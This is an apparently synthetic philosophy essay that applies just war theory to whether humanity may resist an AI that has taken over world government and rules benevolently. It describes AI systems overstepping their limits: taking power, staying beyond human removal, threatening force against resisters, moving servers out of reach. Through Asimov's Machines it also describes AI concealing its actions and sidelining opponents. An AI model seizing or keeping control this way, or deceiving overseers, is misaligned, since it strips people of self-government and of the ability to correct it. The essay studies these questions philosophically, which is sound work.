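# Collective self-determination and human resistance to a benevolent AI ruler

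## The benevolent ruler case and the terms of just war theory

A group has collective self-determination when it makes and revises, through its own institutions, the rules and aims that its members live under. Colonies have claimed it against empires, and states claim it against invaders. Some philosophers hold that only threats to life, limb and personal liberty can justify killing, while others hold that a people may also kill to keep governing itself.

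An artificial intelligence that took over government and governed well would raise this disagreement for humanity as a whole. Suppose everyone lived better under it than before, and no human institution could overrule it. Would humanity have a right to resist, and by what means? Most of the tools for answering this come from just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with which wars, and which acts within them, are permissible.

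### What the ruler gives and what it takes

In the benevolent ruler case, an AI governs the whole world. It keeps the peace, runs the courts and hospitals, pays everyone an income, and does all this better than human governments did. Every person, not just the majority, is better off than she would have been under continued human government. "Better off" here covers health, wealth, safety, free time and the range of private choices. It excludes any value self-government may have, since including that would settle the question by definition.

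Everyone also keeps her personal rights: to life and bodily integrity, to speech, conscience, movement, association, property, privacy and a fair trial, and to her own choice of work, partner and faith. She may denounce the ruler in print and march against it. But people lose the powers that they can hold only together. No parliament, referendum, court or council of humans can make a law, appoint an official, veto a decision, amend the constitution or dismiss the ruler. People may advise the ruler, but it need not follow their advice. The vote is hard to classify, because it belongs to a person but has an effect only inside an institution that can decide something. In this case it is grouped with the collective powers, so people lose it too.

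The case stipulates that the AI ruler is kind and competent. This sets aside the obvious objection that an AI government could be cruel or incompetent, so that we can see what other objections remain. However, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, warns that intuitions deserve less confidence the further a test case is from lived experience, and few cases are further from it than this one. An intuition that humanity should fight the ruler, or be grateful to it, is therefore weak evidence until some principle supports it.

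The case depends on distinguishing personal autonomy, which is a person's control over her own life, from collective self-rule, which is the control people have together over the terms on which they all live. The two usually occur together. Dorota is a school cook in Gdańsk. Under human government, she worked a second job to cover the rent and put off a knee operation. She also sat on the district council once a month, where she once helped save a bus route by eleven votes to nine. Under the ruler, she is free of pain, works three days a week by choice, and takes a boatbuilding class she could never have afforded before. The newspaper prints her rude letter about transport policy, and her choir still elects its conductor and sets its own rule on absences. The ruler has changed her bus route, which shortens her walk from the stop, and has published good reasons for the change.

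Dorota's personal autonomy has grown on any reasonable measure. But there is no longer a meeting at which she and her neighbours could have kept the old route, or one at which they could decide on taxes, schools or the criminal law. The choir still governs itself, but people no longer decide together on the rules that nobody can opt out of. Dorota may not notice for months, since her own vote very rarely settled anything.

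### How the ruler came to power, and how it treats resisters

The case leaves open some facts that may change the verdict on resistance, including how the AI came to power. It may have threatened to use force against anyone who stood in its way and against nobody else. This is a conditional threat, because it takes effect only if the victim resists. The AI may instead have gained power quietly, as ministries and firms passed it one task after another until humans had nothing left to decide. Or a majority may have voted to give everyone's powers away, without the consent of the minority or of later generations. Such a vote would be a form of handoff, a transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. There is a serious argument for handoff from as recently as 2026.

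The arrangement may also be reversible or permanent. It is reversible if the ruler has set a date for giving power back, or if human institutions and the skill of running them survive, so that people could govern again if the ruler withdrew. Under permanent rule, there is no such date and humans have no way to return to governing themselves. Even under reversible rule, humans cannot dismiss the ruler whenever they like, since an arrangement that let them do so would be a different case.

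Finally, the ruler may or may not use force against resisters. One kind of ruler arrests saboteurs and shoots back if they shoot. Another never uses force against anyone, but repairs what resisters break, moves its servers out of reach and continues to govern.

Isaac Asimov imagined an early version of such rule in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*. In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Shortages, famine and unemployment have ended, as an essay in the Deseret News (2026) recounts, and the world government trusts the Machines. Human officials keep their titles, though one admits that his job is largely a sinecure. Then small faults appear. A steel company overproduces by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and an iodine plant in Asia fails because the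 Machine never warned its manager to modernise. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that men connected with these faults belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are deliberately disobeying instructions, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, thinks the Machines caused the faults themselves, not the executives who disobeyed them. A Machine that has data on an executive's tendency to disobey can allow for it in the next instruction, so disobedience achieves nothing. The Machines have moved their opponents out of posts where they could do damage, and have hurt them no more than that required. The former manager of the iodine plant, for example, is now an engineer on lower pay. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always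 at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand.

Her answer confuses control over events with authority over rules. A parliament that cannot prevent a drought still decides how to share out the water, and the Machines have taken over decisions of that kind. In other respects the story fits the case fairly well. The Machines took power quietly, no one can remove them, and they meet resistance without violence. It differs from the case in that the Machines hide what they are doing and leave some of their opponents worse off.

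Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without conquest or scheming by AI. Firms, states and cultural institutions replace people with more competitive AI, and once these institutions no longer depend on human labour and thought, votes and consumer choices lose their influence over them. People might stay prosperous for some time, on capital income or state payments, while their influence over the economy's direction shrinks towards nothing. The benevolent ruler case keeps this loss of influence but stipulates that the prosperity lasts.

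### When force is permissible

Traditional just war theory sets six conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. Lazar's encyclopedia entry treats only proportionality and last resort (also called necessity) as strictly required. The other conditions matter because they help determine whether those two are met. For instance, a war without a just cause does very little good to weigh against the deaths it causes.

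Individual self-defence has a shorter list of conditions. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) gives four: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some ground for preferring her interests to her target's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and it is necessary to avert the threat. The usual ground for preferring the defender is that the target is liable. The table's definitions of liability and proportionality follow Jeff McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*.

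| Term | Meaning | Example from self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A wrong of the right kind, and grave enough, to answer with force | A man who comes at a woman with an axe gives her one; a man who outbids her for a house does not |
| Liability | Having lost, through one's own conduct, the right not to suffer harm in defence of others | The man with the axe has no complaint if she breaks his arm to stop him |
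| Necessity | No other way of averting the threat is morally better | If she can stop him by knocking him out, she may not kill him |
| Narrow proportionality | The harm to a liable person stays within what he is liable to | She may not shoot a man to stop him treading on her foot, even if nothing else would stop him |
| Wide proportionality | The harm to people who are not liable stays within what the good achieved can justify | She may not stop the man with the axe by blowing up a crowded shop |
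| Lesser-evil justification | A justification for harming people who are not liable, because this prevents a much greater harm | Running for her life, she may knock over a passer-by and bruise him |

Liability and lesser evil justify harm in different ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe compare a jealous attacker, whose victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him, with a workman who dies when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five other people. The attacker has no right not to be harmed by the grenade, so he has no claim to compensation and may not fight back. The workman keeps his right not to be harmed, but saving the five overrides it. Because a lesser-evil justification overrides a right, the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done.

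McMahan adds that the two justifications can combine. If a defender could permissibly injure an innocent bystander in saving her own life, she may instead inflict that extra injury on the attacker, beyond what he is liable to suffer. So a defence can be permissible even if it fails narrow proportionality, but not if it fails wide proportionality, because then no other justification is left.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, and Parry and Frowe set out three main answers. On the culpability account, only someone blameworthy for an unjust threat is liable. The responsibility account, which McMahan defends, does not require blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable because she chose to do something that she knew carried a risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account does not require even that choice, so a person is liable if the wind blows her down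 a well onto someone trapped at the bottom.

The choice between these accounts affects whether the engineers and clerks who keep a benevolent ruler running are liable to harm. They mean well and have good evidence that they are helping, so they are probably not liable on the culpability account. They might be liable on the responsibility account, provided that the rule they help to impose is a wrong. If the machine itself has no rights, breaking it needs no liability justification, but any harm to the people who depend on it still needs some justification.

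Necessity, unlike proportionality, compares a defence with other means to the same end. A defence is necessary if it is the morally best of these means, given the chance of success and the harm to everyone involved. The morally best means is not always the one that does the least total harm. A defender who can save herself either by breaking her attacker's arm or by injuring a bystander somewhat less severely should break the arm, because only the attacker is liable to be harmed.

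Proportionality weighs the good effects of defence against the bad ones, which requires a comparison with what would happen without it. McMahan doubts that any general formula picks out the right comparison in every case. Here the likely candidates give much the same result, and it weakens the case for resistance. Unlike the victim of an ordinary attack, who dies without defence, people who do nothing under the benevolent ruler live long and comfortable lives, so resisters cannot claim to be rescuing anyone from death or poverty. The good they can claim is self-rule, which they must weigh against the deaths in the fighting and the loss of the ruler's benefits to people who did nothing wrong.

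How much weight self-rule has in that balance depends on one's view of what defensive wars are for. Reductivists hold that only the principles that justify killing between individuals can justify killing in war. On the standard version of this view, a just war consists of many justified acts of self-defence and defence of others, and the community has no claim to fight beyond the claims of its members. Collectivists hold that political communities have moral claims in war beyond the sum of their members' rights of self-defence. On this view, a community may have something to fight for, such as its common life or self-rule, even when no member's life or liberty is in danger.

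A philosopher may be neither a reductivist nor a collectivist. As Lazar points out, one may think that war has principles of its own, because of its scale or its uncertainty, without thinking that groups matter apart from their members. But reductivists and collectivists disagree most about purely political aggression, a takeover in which only who governs is at stake. The standard example is the bloodless invasion. Resisting a benevolent ruler is harder to justify than resisting most invaders, because the ruler leaves everyone better off. A reductivist who wants to defend resistance must show that the takeover harms some individual's vital interest, one important enough to defend by killing. A collectivist doesn't have to show this, but must show that humanity, which has never had a common government to lose, is the kind of group that can hold a claim to rule itself.

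## The argument that self-defence cannot justify purely political defence

Reductivism puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks war is an exception to ordinary morality, since wearing a uniform does not obviously change what one person may do to another. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense*, a paper that rejects much of the view, reports that most writers on the ethics of war now combine reductivism with individualism, the belief that states and other groups have no special moral status.

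Reductivism works well for some wars. In *The Myth of National Self-Defence* (2014), David Rodin quotes McMahan's way of building up to such wars from individual self-defence. It starts with one person fighting off an attacker, then two people fighting off someone who threatens both, then larger and more closely coordinated groups, until the violence reaches the scale of a war. No step seems to require a new principle. If an army comes to massacre or enslave a population, people's rights to defend themselves and each other are enough to explain why they may fight back.

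Reductivism is also morally attractive because it makes states justify the killing they do. Rodin recalls how much killing people have been willing to accept for the sake of a state's survival. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the classic modern defence of the traditional view, allowed the deliberate killing of civilians in a "supreme emergency". The Cold War superpowers were ready to destroy most life on Earth rather than lose their sovereignty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule out the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake. A reductivist asks whose life or liberty such killing would protect, and sometimes there is no good answer.

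### The bloodless invasion

Reductivism cannot easily justify killing invaders who do not want to hurt anyone. Richard Norman, one of the first to press this problem, already held a strong presumption against killing. In *The Case for Pacifism* (1988), he argued that this presumption may not be absolute, but that neither the conditions of just war theory nor the hoped-for results of a war can easily override it. He discussed self-defence in *Ethics, Killing and War* (1995). According to *'Just war' or just war?*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, Norman asked whether a person may kill merely to protect her property, and then questioned Walzer's analogy between her right to defend herself and a political community's right to do so. If her right does not permit killing for property, it is hard to see how it could support killing for territory or sovereignty.

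Rodin developed the problem at length in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). In a summary published by the Carnegie Council, he distinguishes two ways of justifying a right of national defence. The reductive strategy treats this right as an application of the individual right of self-defence. The analogical strategy gives the state a right of its own, modelled on the individual's. Rodin rejects both, but only his case against the reductive strategy matters here, because the analogical strategy is a form of collectivism.

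Reductivists can easily answer some of that case. Rodin points out that soldiers may kill enemies who are not fighting at the time and may press a long counter-offensive, neither of which looks like self-defence. But a reductivist can reply that people may also defend others, and that a retreating army may still threaten the defenders' comrades or civilians later.

The bloodless invasion is a harder case. Suppose a foreign army plans to annex part of a country and will use force only against people who openly resist. Rodin holds that a person may kill to protect her most central rights, those to life, limb and liberty. Her rights to her country's independence and territory are lesser ones. The annexation violates only these lesser rights, so on the reductive strategy nobody may kill to prevent it. Yet just war theory and international law both give the country a right to fight. *Toward a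 Collectivist National Defense* suggests the Falklands War of 1982 as the nearest real case.

Rodin adds that people usually think national defence is justified even if fighting would endanger more citizens than giving in would. So protecting citizens' lives cannot be the purpose of the right of national defence, or at least not its only purpose.

### Lazar's eight premises

Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression* (2014), turns the example into a formal argument against reductivism, which he calls reductionism. In plain words, its premises are these:

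1. According to reductivism, killing in war is permissible only under the principles that make killing permissible between individuals.
2. There are two such principles. One permits intentional killing in defence of oneself or others. The other permits killing as a foreseen side effect, when that is the lesser evil.
3. Even on the most permissive plausible view of self-defence, a defender may intentionally kill someone only to protect a vital interest, unless that person is culpable for the threat.
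4. The same limit applies to killing as a side effect: only a vital interest can justify it, unless the victim is culpable.
5. Defenders in a war cannot repel the aggressor without killing many people who are not culpable, some of them intentionally and some as a side effect.
6. In some wars, the aggressor threatens only the victims' interest in their own state's continued control of a territory.
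7. This is not one of an individual's vital interests.
8. If a theory of the ethics of war cannot endorse lethal defence against purely political aggression, that is reason enough to reject it.

Lazar draws three conclusions, each of which depends on the one before:

- From premises 2 to 7, defenders against purely political aggression may not, under the ordinary principles, kill all the people whom they must kill to win.
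- With premise 1, it follows that reductivism cannot justify such a war.
- With premise 8, it follows that reductivism is false.

Premise 1 states only what all reductivists believe. Premise 2 identifies the standard version of reductivism, whose supporters think people have rights that protect them even when harming them would do more good. A consequentialist, who judges acts or rules by their results alone, could accept premise 1 and reject premise 2.

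Lazar wants to show that reductivism permits too little, so in premises 3 and 4 he grants it the loosest rule of proportionality that anyone could plausibly hold. If defenders cannot justify the war under that rule, they cannot justify it under a stricter one either. Many legal systems have a stricter rule. The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, permits deadly force in self-defence only against death, serious bodily injury, forcible rape or kidnapping.

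The looser rule makes an exception for attackers who are to blame, whose interests count for less. Suppose a man sets out to burn down an empty house. If he acts from spite and nothing else will stop him, then under this rule the owner may perhaps kill him, though only her property is at stake. If a swindler has convinced him that the house is his own and due for demolition, she may not kill him. The better an attacker's excuse, the more his interests count, so killing someone who is barely to blame requires nearly as much at stake as killing someone innocent.

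The rule for side effects follows from the usual limit on lesser-evil justifications, that the harm averted must be much greater than the harm done. Since the harm done here is death, Lazar concludes that defenders may kill bystanders only to protect the vital interests of a greater number of people. Some philosophers let people give their own interests extra weight. Lazar thinks that even they could not plausibly allow a person to kill an innocent bystander for anything less than a vital interest. (His wording of premise 4 is slightly too strict. Read literally, it forbids killing a bystander who contributed nothing to the danger, even to save many lives. The list above follows his discussion instead.)

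Premise 5 matters because of the exception for culpable people. If defenders killed only invaders who were fully to blame, the exception might cover every death, and a war for purely political interests could be proportionate. But in real wars, armies that fight where people live also kill civilians. Even on conservative estimates, recent wars have killed at least as many civilians as combatants. Lazar cites figures of three to five civilian deaths for every military casualty in Iraq between March 2003 and June 2006.

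He also thinks that defenders intentionally kill many soldiers who are not culpable. Some have good excuses, and others contribute almost nothing to the takeover. Even criminal courts, which have time and formal procedures, punish some innocent people, and an army under fire is unlikely to do better. This second claim is controversial, since many reductivists believe that all soldiers on the unjust side are to some degree culpable. But the argument doesn't need it, because the civilian deaths are enough.

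To support premise 7, Lazar imagines that Scotland votes for independence. Citizens in the rest of the United Kingdom would lose their state's control of Scottish territory, but he thinks nobody would compare this with being kidnapped or killed. He makes the same judgement, with less confidence, about people who lose the vote.

Lazar gives two reasons for premise 8. The first is that law and military practice already treat sovereignty as something a country may fight for. Gerald Lang (2005), in his review *War and Self-Defense*, notes that wars of national defence are the only ones that the United Nations Charter allows without explicit authorisation. The second is that independence seems to be part of what justifies fighting even when the invader also threatens lives. *Against the Odds* (2024), an essay on Ukraine in the Blog of the APA, separates the question of why a country may fight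 when it will probably lose from the question of why it may fight for its independence at all. Lazar does not claim that these reasons prove premise 8, and he admits that a reductivist may simply deny it.

### The reply that bloodless invasions never happen

Lazar expects premise 6 to meet the most resistance. The objection is that there have been few if any bloodless invasions, so it doesn't matter if a theory gives an odd verdict on them.

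One answer is that a moral theory has to get imaginary cases right too. If it would be permissible to resist a bloodless invasion, then a theory that forbids doing so is mistaken, even if such an invasion never happens. Reductivists cannot easily object to this, because they base their own theory largely on invented cases about runaway trolleys and innocent attackers.

Lazar also questions the historical evidence. Most invaders want control, and they kill because people get in their way. The number of deaths in a war therefore does not show whether it was purely political. That depends on what the invader would have done if nobody had resisted. Lazar suggests that American and British forces might have pursued only political goals in Iraq if the Iraqis had surrendered. A leaked version of the British rules of engagement from 2006 allowed lethal force only to prevent loss of life, or to protect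 equipment whose loss could endanger life. He concedes that this is speculation, and rules of engagement are weak evidence of what an army would do.

Finally, he argues that if everyone accepted that a country may not fight a bloodless invader, governments wanting their neighbours' land would have a strong reason to invade bloodlessly. Such invasions may be rare now partly because governments expect people to fight back.

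A subtler reply is that even if the invader wants only control, it will kill people who resist. This reply depends on whether a conditional threat can justify lethal defence, which is a separate problem.

### Accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise

The argument shows that some beliefs conflict, but not which of them to drop. Someone who is surer of premise 8 than of reductivism will reject reductivism, as Lazar prefers to do. Someone who is surer of reductivism will conclude that countries may not fight wars of this kind, as Norman and Rodin did. Lazar thinks this second conclusion is the more consistent one for a reductivist. Reductivists say that the traditional morality of war rests on a mistake about the importance of states, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if correcting so large a mistake left the traditional verdicts on national defence unchanged.

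Accepting the conclusion means giving up the right of national self-defence against most invaders, because most want to replace one government with another. Rodin thinks this supposed right is a myth. He still allows lethal defence against what he calls genocidal aggression, a broad term that covers mass threats to life, bodily integrity and basic liberty, and the mass expulsion of people from their homes. It also covers attacks that leave a population with no working state, since hardly any right is secure in anarchy. He denies that his position is pacifism or advice to surrender. He considers political aggression a great evil and wants people to develop other institutions to prevent it.

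Rodin compares a state with a chocolate company to show that self-government alone is not worth killing for. Cadbury had been independent since 1824. Its Quaker founding family built a model village for the workers, and the firm kept up a tradition of social responsibility long after the family had sold it. In 2010 Kraft, an American food conglomerate, bought Cadbury in a hostile takeover. The top executives left within a day, and Kraft closed a historic factory despite assurances that it would not. The public debated how to save Cadbury, but nobody proposed killing anyone to do it. Yet Cadbury had much of what Walzer values in a political community, including a shared way of life that its members had made and handed on. Rodin asks why this value can justify a war in defence of a state if it does not justify even one death in defence of a company.

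The obvious differences between Kraft's takeover of Cadbury and a political conquest do little to explain why only the conquest might justify killing. The takeover was legal, but if Kraft had used fraud, and killing one of its officers had been the only way to stop it, most people would still think the killing wrong. Cadbury was not a democracy, but neither was Poland when Germany invaded it. And the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer that its employees own and govern democratically, has no more right to armed defence than Cadbury had.

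The comparison is also weak because people cannot resign from the criminal law or the tax system in the same way that a Cadbury worker could resign from the firm. The takeover also happened under laws that British voters could change, and Rodin himself says that only a state can redistribute wealth by force or run the courts. So losing one's say in a state is a different kind of loss from losing one's firm, though that difference does not settle whether the loss is grave enough to kill for.

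Other philosophers try to keep both reductivism and national defence by changing the premises. Some revise premises 3 and 4 so that many small interests, such as millions of people each losing a little political control, can perhaps add up to something worth killing for. Lazar objects that this makes a country's right to defend itself depend on its population. In a war over territory between India and Pakistan, India would be entitled to kill more people because it has 1.2 billion citizens and Pakistan has 200 million, which nobody believes. One could reply that each extra citizen adds less than the last, but then the weight of a person's interest would depend on the size of her group, and the view would no longer be individualist.

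Consequentialists reject premise 2. Those who judge each act by its results will often have to recommend surrender, since war usually does far more harm than losing political control. Those who judge general rules by their results have a stronger case for resistance, because they can argue that a practice of resisting invaders discourages invasion and keeps relations between states stable. Lazar sees some promise in this argument, but he thinks it is reductivist only in a minimal sense, because it permits killing for the sake of the international order, which has no equivalent in ordinary self-defence.

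Premise 7 has opponents too. Cécile Fabre, a reductivist, holds that people need control over their political environment to have a minimally decent life, though she has since written that sovereignty rights are not important enough to justify killing. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* keeps the idea that one morality governs both war and ordinary life, but drops the assumption that only individuals' interests count. On this view, a war for independence may be proportionate because it protects a good that belongs to the community. The paper concludes that Rodin's reasons for accepting the conclusion are only as strong as his case against collectivist alternatives like this one.

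### The argument applied to the benevolent ruler

Premises 1 to 4 concern what one person may do to another, so they apply under an AI ruler as they do elsewhere. Premise 6 is true by stipulation. A reductivist cannot reply that such takeovers never happen, because the question is what people would be permitted to do if one did. The ruler also falls outside Rodin's broad category of genocidal aggression, since people under its rule have working courts, hospitals and police.

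Premise 5 may fail. Lazar says that it describes actual wars, and that a war without innocent deaths is conceivable. An invader needs soldiers, but an AI ruler might depend mostly on data centres and power lines. If resisters could disable these without killing anyone, the first conclusion would not apply to them, because it concerns only resistance that kills. Whether they could do so would depend largely on whether people needed the machines to stay alive.

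If resistance did kill people, it would be harder to justify than killing in an ordinary war. The ruler's well-meaning engineers and clerks are less culpable than most invading soldiers, so the exception in premise 3 would rarely cover them.

Lazar's objection about population size has little force in the case of a benevolent AI ruler, because humanity has no rival population whose claim could be larger or smaller. Billions of people have each lost a share in government, and these small losses could add up to an enormous total, but the same people's gains in health, income and safety must be added up too. If a large enough sum of lesser interests can justify killing innocent people, it might also justify killing resisters to keep the ruler in power.

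The consequentialist appeal to deterrence mostly fails once a single AI governs the whole world, because there may be no future invader for resistance to discourage. Deterrence could still matter while the takeover was under way, when resistance might put off others from trying the same thing. Rodin's position also becomes harsher, because a people that gives up its right to fight an invading state can still turn to other governments and international bodies, but under the AI ruler no human institution has the power to help.

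As for premise 7, people under the ruler lose more than the British would if they lost Scotland, because they lose political power everywhere and at every level. Whether that makes the interest vital depends on the value of a person's share in self-rule, which Lazar's example does not establish.

Premise 8 is the hardest to apply to a benevolent AI ruler. It would imply that any theory that forbids killing to end the ruler's control is false for that reason. Very few people can have a settled conviction about this. The laws and military practices that Lazar cites developed around attacks by one state on another, most of which left the victims worse off. Lazar also supports the premise by arguing that independence counts for something in ordinary wars. But in those wars it counts alongside lives and homes, and a consideration can strengthen a justification without being sufficient by itself.

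*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* counters that if people had no permission to prefer their own self-government, they would have to give in to any aggressor who would make them better off, which it considers plainly unacceptable. Suppose a rich, well-run country annexed a poor, badly run neighbour, hurt nobody, and raised everyone's standard of living. Many people would still think the neighbour had a right to fight, so their belief does not depend on the invader doing harm. It may depend on something absent from rule by a benevolent AI, such as one people setting itself above another.

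The first two conclusions therefore apply to any resistance that must kill innocent people, provided that a share in self-rule is not a vital interest. The third has much less support here than it has in the case of states. Before extending the argument to humanity, someone who believes that a country may shoot at bloodless invaders has to identify what the invaders would destroy that is worth killing for, and then find out whether the ruler destroys it too.

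## Whether the ruler's readiness to use force justifies resisting

An invader who wants only to govern still has to deal with people who refuse to obey. As McMahan points out in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, nobody conquers a country by saying "Give us your oil! If you don't, we'll go away!" Some reductivists use this threat of force to justify national defence. They argue that if the invader will kill anyone who resists, lives are at stake, and people may kill to protect lives. Because this argument doesn't rely on the value of self-government, it might also justify resisting an AI that governed superbly, if the AI was ready to use force against people who disobeyed it.

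### The mugger

The usual model is a robber who says "your money or your life". McMahan (2004), in *War as Self-Defense*, discussed Rodin's example of a robber who will kill his victim unless she gives him a dollar. McMahan agreed with Rodin that she may not kill a man just to keep a dollar, but thought Rodin had missed an option between paying and killing. She could kick the robber in the shin and try to knock the gun from his hand, and this would surely be proportionate. If that failed, the robber would try to kill her, and she could then kill him in self-defence.

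Trying this would be foolish if it put her life at high risk. Her only choices would then be to pay the robber or kill him immediately, and McMahan doubted that a threat alone could make paying the only acceptable one. Even in 2004, he was unsure whether this argument worked.

One might object that killing an attacker can't be necessary if the victim could save her life by paying. McMahan answers that she also loses something by giving in. Someone who retreats from an attacker loses her right to stay where she is. Force may be necessary to prevent that loss, so the question is whether the force is proportionate to it. Similarly, a people loses something when it surrenders to an invader or an AI, so the necessity requirement alone does not rule out resistance.

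In his later work, McMahan borrows a comparison from the philosopher Thomas Hurka to show why the threat matters. A thief snatches a woman's purse, which contains $10, from a café table and runs. The least harmful way to stop him is to shoot him in the leg, but she must let him go. If a mugger with a gun instead corners her in an alley and demands the same purse, she may plausibly shoot him in the leg. The mugger violates more of her rights than the thief does because he also puts her in serious danger, and he is more to blame because he is willing to wound or kill someone for $10.

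McMahan points out an odd consequence of this reasoning. The smaller an aggressor's aim, the more culpable he is for being ready to kill for it. An AI prepared to kill to end hunger would be less culpable than an army prepared to kill for a fishing ground, so the ruler's good aims count somewhat in its favour even when it is ready to kill for them.

### What sets off the killing

Lazar divides the mugging into four moments:

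- At T0, the mugger threatens to take the victim's wallet.
- At T1, she defends herself proportionately, for example by pushing him away.
- At T2, he tries to kill her.
- At T3, she may kill him to save her life.

If a person knows that someone will attack her, and waiting would reduce her chances of survival, it seems that she may kill him before he attacks. The same would apply to people facing an invasion. Lazar accepts that a defender need not always wait for an attack to begin. An imminent attack is good evidence that the danger is real and that force is necessary, but people can have good evidence earlier.

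Lazar's objection concerns what would provoke the attack at T2. A coercive aggressor will kill the victim if she resists in any way, whereas a defensive aggressor takes what he wants and uses lethal force only if somebody threatens his life. Lazar thinks a purely political invader could easily be defensive in this sense. It could occupy the ministries and power stations, threaten nobody, and shoot only at people who attacked its soldiers.

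Against a defensive aggressor, the argument is circular. Suppose a man is insulting a woman, and she knows that if she tries to kill him for it, he will try to kill her first. That danger doesn't give her a reason to kill him, because he would be responding to her wrong, and she can avoid the danger by not committing it. The defensive mugger's victim is in the same position, unless she may already kill him to keep her wallet. She can count the danger at T2 in her favour only by assuming that lethal force at T1 is permissible, which is what she was trying to show.

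A reductivist might reply that the aggressor's violence at T2 would be wrong whatever the victim had done, because he could save himself by leaving. Lazar answers that an individual soldier often can't leave safely. This answer would not help an AI ruler, which could withdraw its machines without risking anyone's life. But Lazar also has a more general answer, which applies to machines as well as soldiers. Even if the violence at T2 would be unjustified, the victim may not harm someone now to prevent a danger that will arise only if she acts wrongly.

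The circularity objection does not defeat the argument when the aggressor is coercive. The victim may push the mugger away whether or not he would respond by trying to kill her, so she can count his response without assuming that she may kill him. Lazar says that the objection covers coercive threats too, but it does so only if the aggressor would carry them out solely in response to lethal resistance. He concedes that people could probably justify lethal defence against an army that crossed the border promising to kill anyone who resisted.

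### Escalating one step at a time

A reductivist could try to extend this result to defensive aggressors by starting with mild resistance. Suppose the victim pushes the mugger, and he responds by pushing her harder. She now faces a larger threat, so she may use more force. If he keeps escalating, she will eventually be entitled to kill him. Similarly, people facing an invasion might form a human chain around a government building, so that the soldiers could take it only by threatening their lives. If the people in the chain could then kill in self-defence, it seems pointless to require them to form it first.

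Lazar replies with an example in which a man wants to pinch a woman. She tries to pinch him first, he adds a punch, she hits back harder, and the fight escalates until only killing him would stop him. If the step-by-step argument worked, she would be justified in killing him at the outset to avoid a pinch, which is absurd.

The example shows only that a defender may not skip to the last step. If the man escalates until he is trying to kill her, she may defend her life, however trivial the quarrel was at first. Lazar himself suggests that people who rely on this argument should actually take the intermediate steps, resisting non-violently and using lethal force only once the aggressor has begun to threaten their vital interests.

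The step-by-step argument doesn't apply when the victim has no intermediate steps to take. A much stronger mugger might hold her still while he takes her wallet, or he might grab it and run until only a bullet could reach him. In either case, only killing him would save the wallet, and no lesser resistance would provoke him to attack her.

### Whether an aggressor can leave people with no permissible defence

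By 2014, McMahan had largely given up his original argument. He still saw its appeal, since the mugger has forced the choice on his victim and she doesn't owe it to him to risk her life to spare him a disproportionate injury. But Hurka and others had persuaded him that he was probably wrong. If she can be reasonably certain that the mugger will leave her alone once he has the purse, killing him over $10 is disproportionate. Even shooting him in the leg may be disproportionate, because it could lead to a death.

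Many people find it unacceptable that a wrongdoer could make it wrong for his victim to resist by ensuring that resistance would kill bystanders. Walzer holds that nobody can make it morally impossible for a people to defend itself. If an aggressor hides among civilians, he thinks, the defenders may attack anyway, and the aggressor is responsible for the civilian deaths. McMahan disagrees. He argues that someone who could escape a flood only by killing several bystanders may not do so, and that the bystanders' claim to live is no weaker when a villain has caused the danger. An AI ruler could create the same problem unintentionally, for instance by running hospitals on the same machines as the government.

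McMahan allows that an aggressor who deliberately blocks milder kinds of defence becomes liable to more harm. If a man makes breaking his nose the only way his victim can stop him from giving her a painful pinch, she may break it, but she still may not kill him. Before a war, however, political leaders are usually the ones who block the other side's milder options, so their soldiers do not become liable to more harm. By the same reasoning, an AI's threats would not make its engineers and clerks liable to more harm unless they helped to make the threats or carry them out.

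McMahan still thinks that war is sometimes permissible against what he calls lesser aggression, in which the aggressor does not aim to kill or seriously harm anyone but will do so if necessary. He thinks the threat to kill resisters is one of several considerations that can help to justify such a war. In the Falklands War, 650 Argentine combatants died in a dispute over islands with 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thinks that this may have been proportionate, but that killing 100,000 would not have been.

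### Rodin's objection and Steinhoff's reply

In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, Rodin treats the aggressor's threat as a reason not to fight. Steinhoff quotes his main claims in *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*. If people can protect a lesser interest only by provoking an attack on their lives, the likely deaths count against protecting it. Even a non-violent barricade may become impermissible if the invader will kill people because of it. Rodin concludes that war against political aggression is often self-defeating, because it is likely to harm the vital interests of the people it is meant to benefit more than surrender would.

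Steinhoff accuses Rodin of confusing narrow and wide proportionality. As a claim about what a defender may do to an aggressor, Rodin's principle has the clearly backwards result that she may use more force against a pickpocket than against an armed mugger, because only the mugger threatens her life. Steinhoff thinks the mugger's threat makes him liable to more harm, because by dictating at gunpoint what she does with her own hands, he takes control of her body and briefly enslaves her.

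Rodin has in mind deaths among the people whom the war should protect, so these deaths concern wide proportionality. Someone who kills a mugger and twelve bystanders with one shotgun blast acts disproportionately, but it doesn't follow that killing the mugger alone would have been disproportionate.

Steinhoff is right that Rodin's argument does not show that the mugger has a complaint. But a defence must also be proportionate in the wide sense, and many defences are not. Hurka's example, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which gave NATO a just cause for war. Most people think a military response would still have been horribly wrong, because it risked a global nuclear war.

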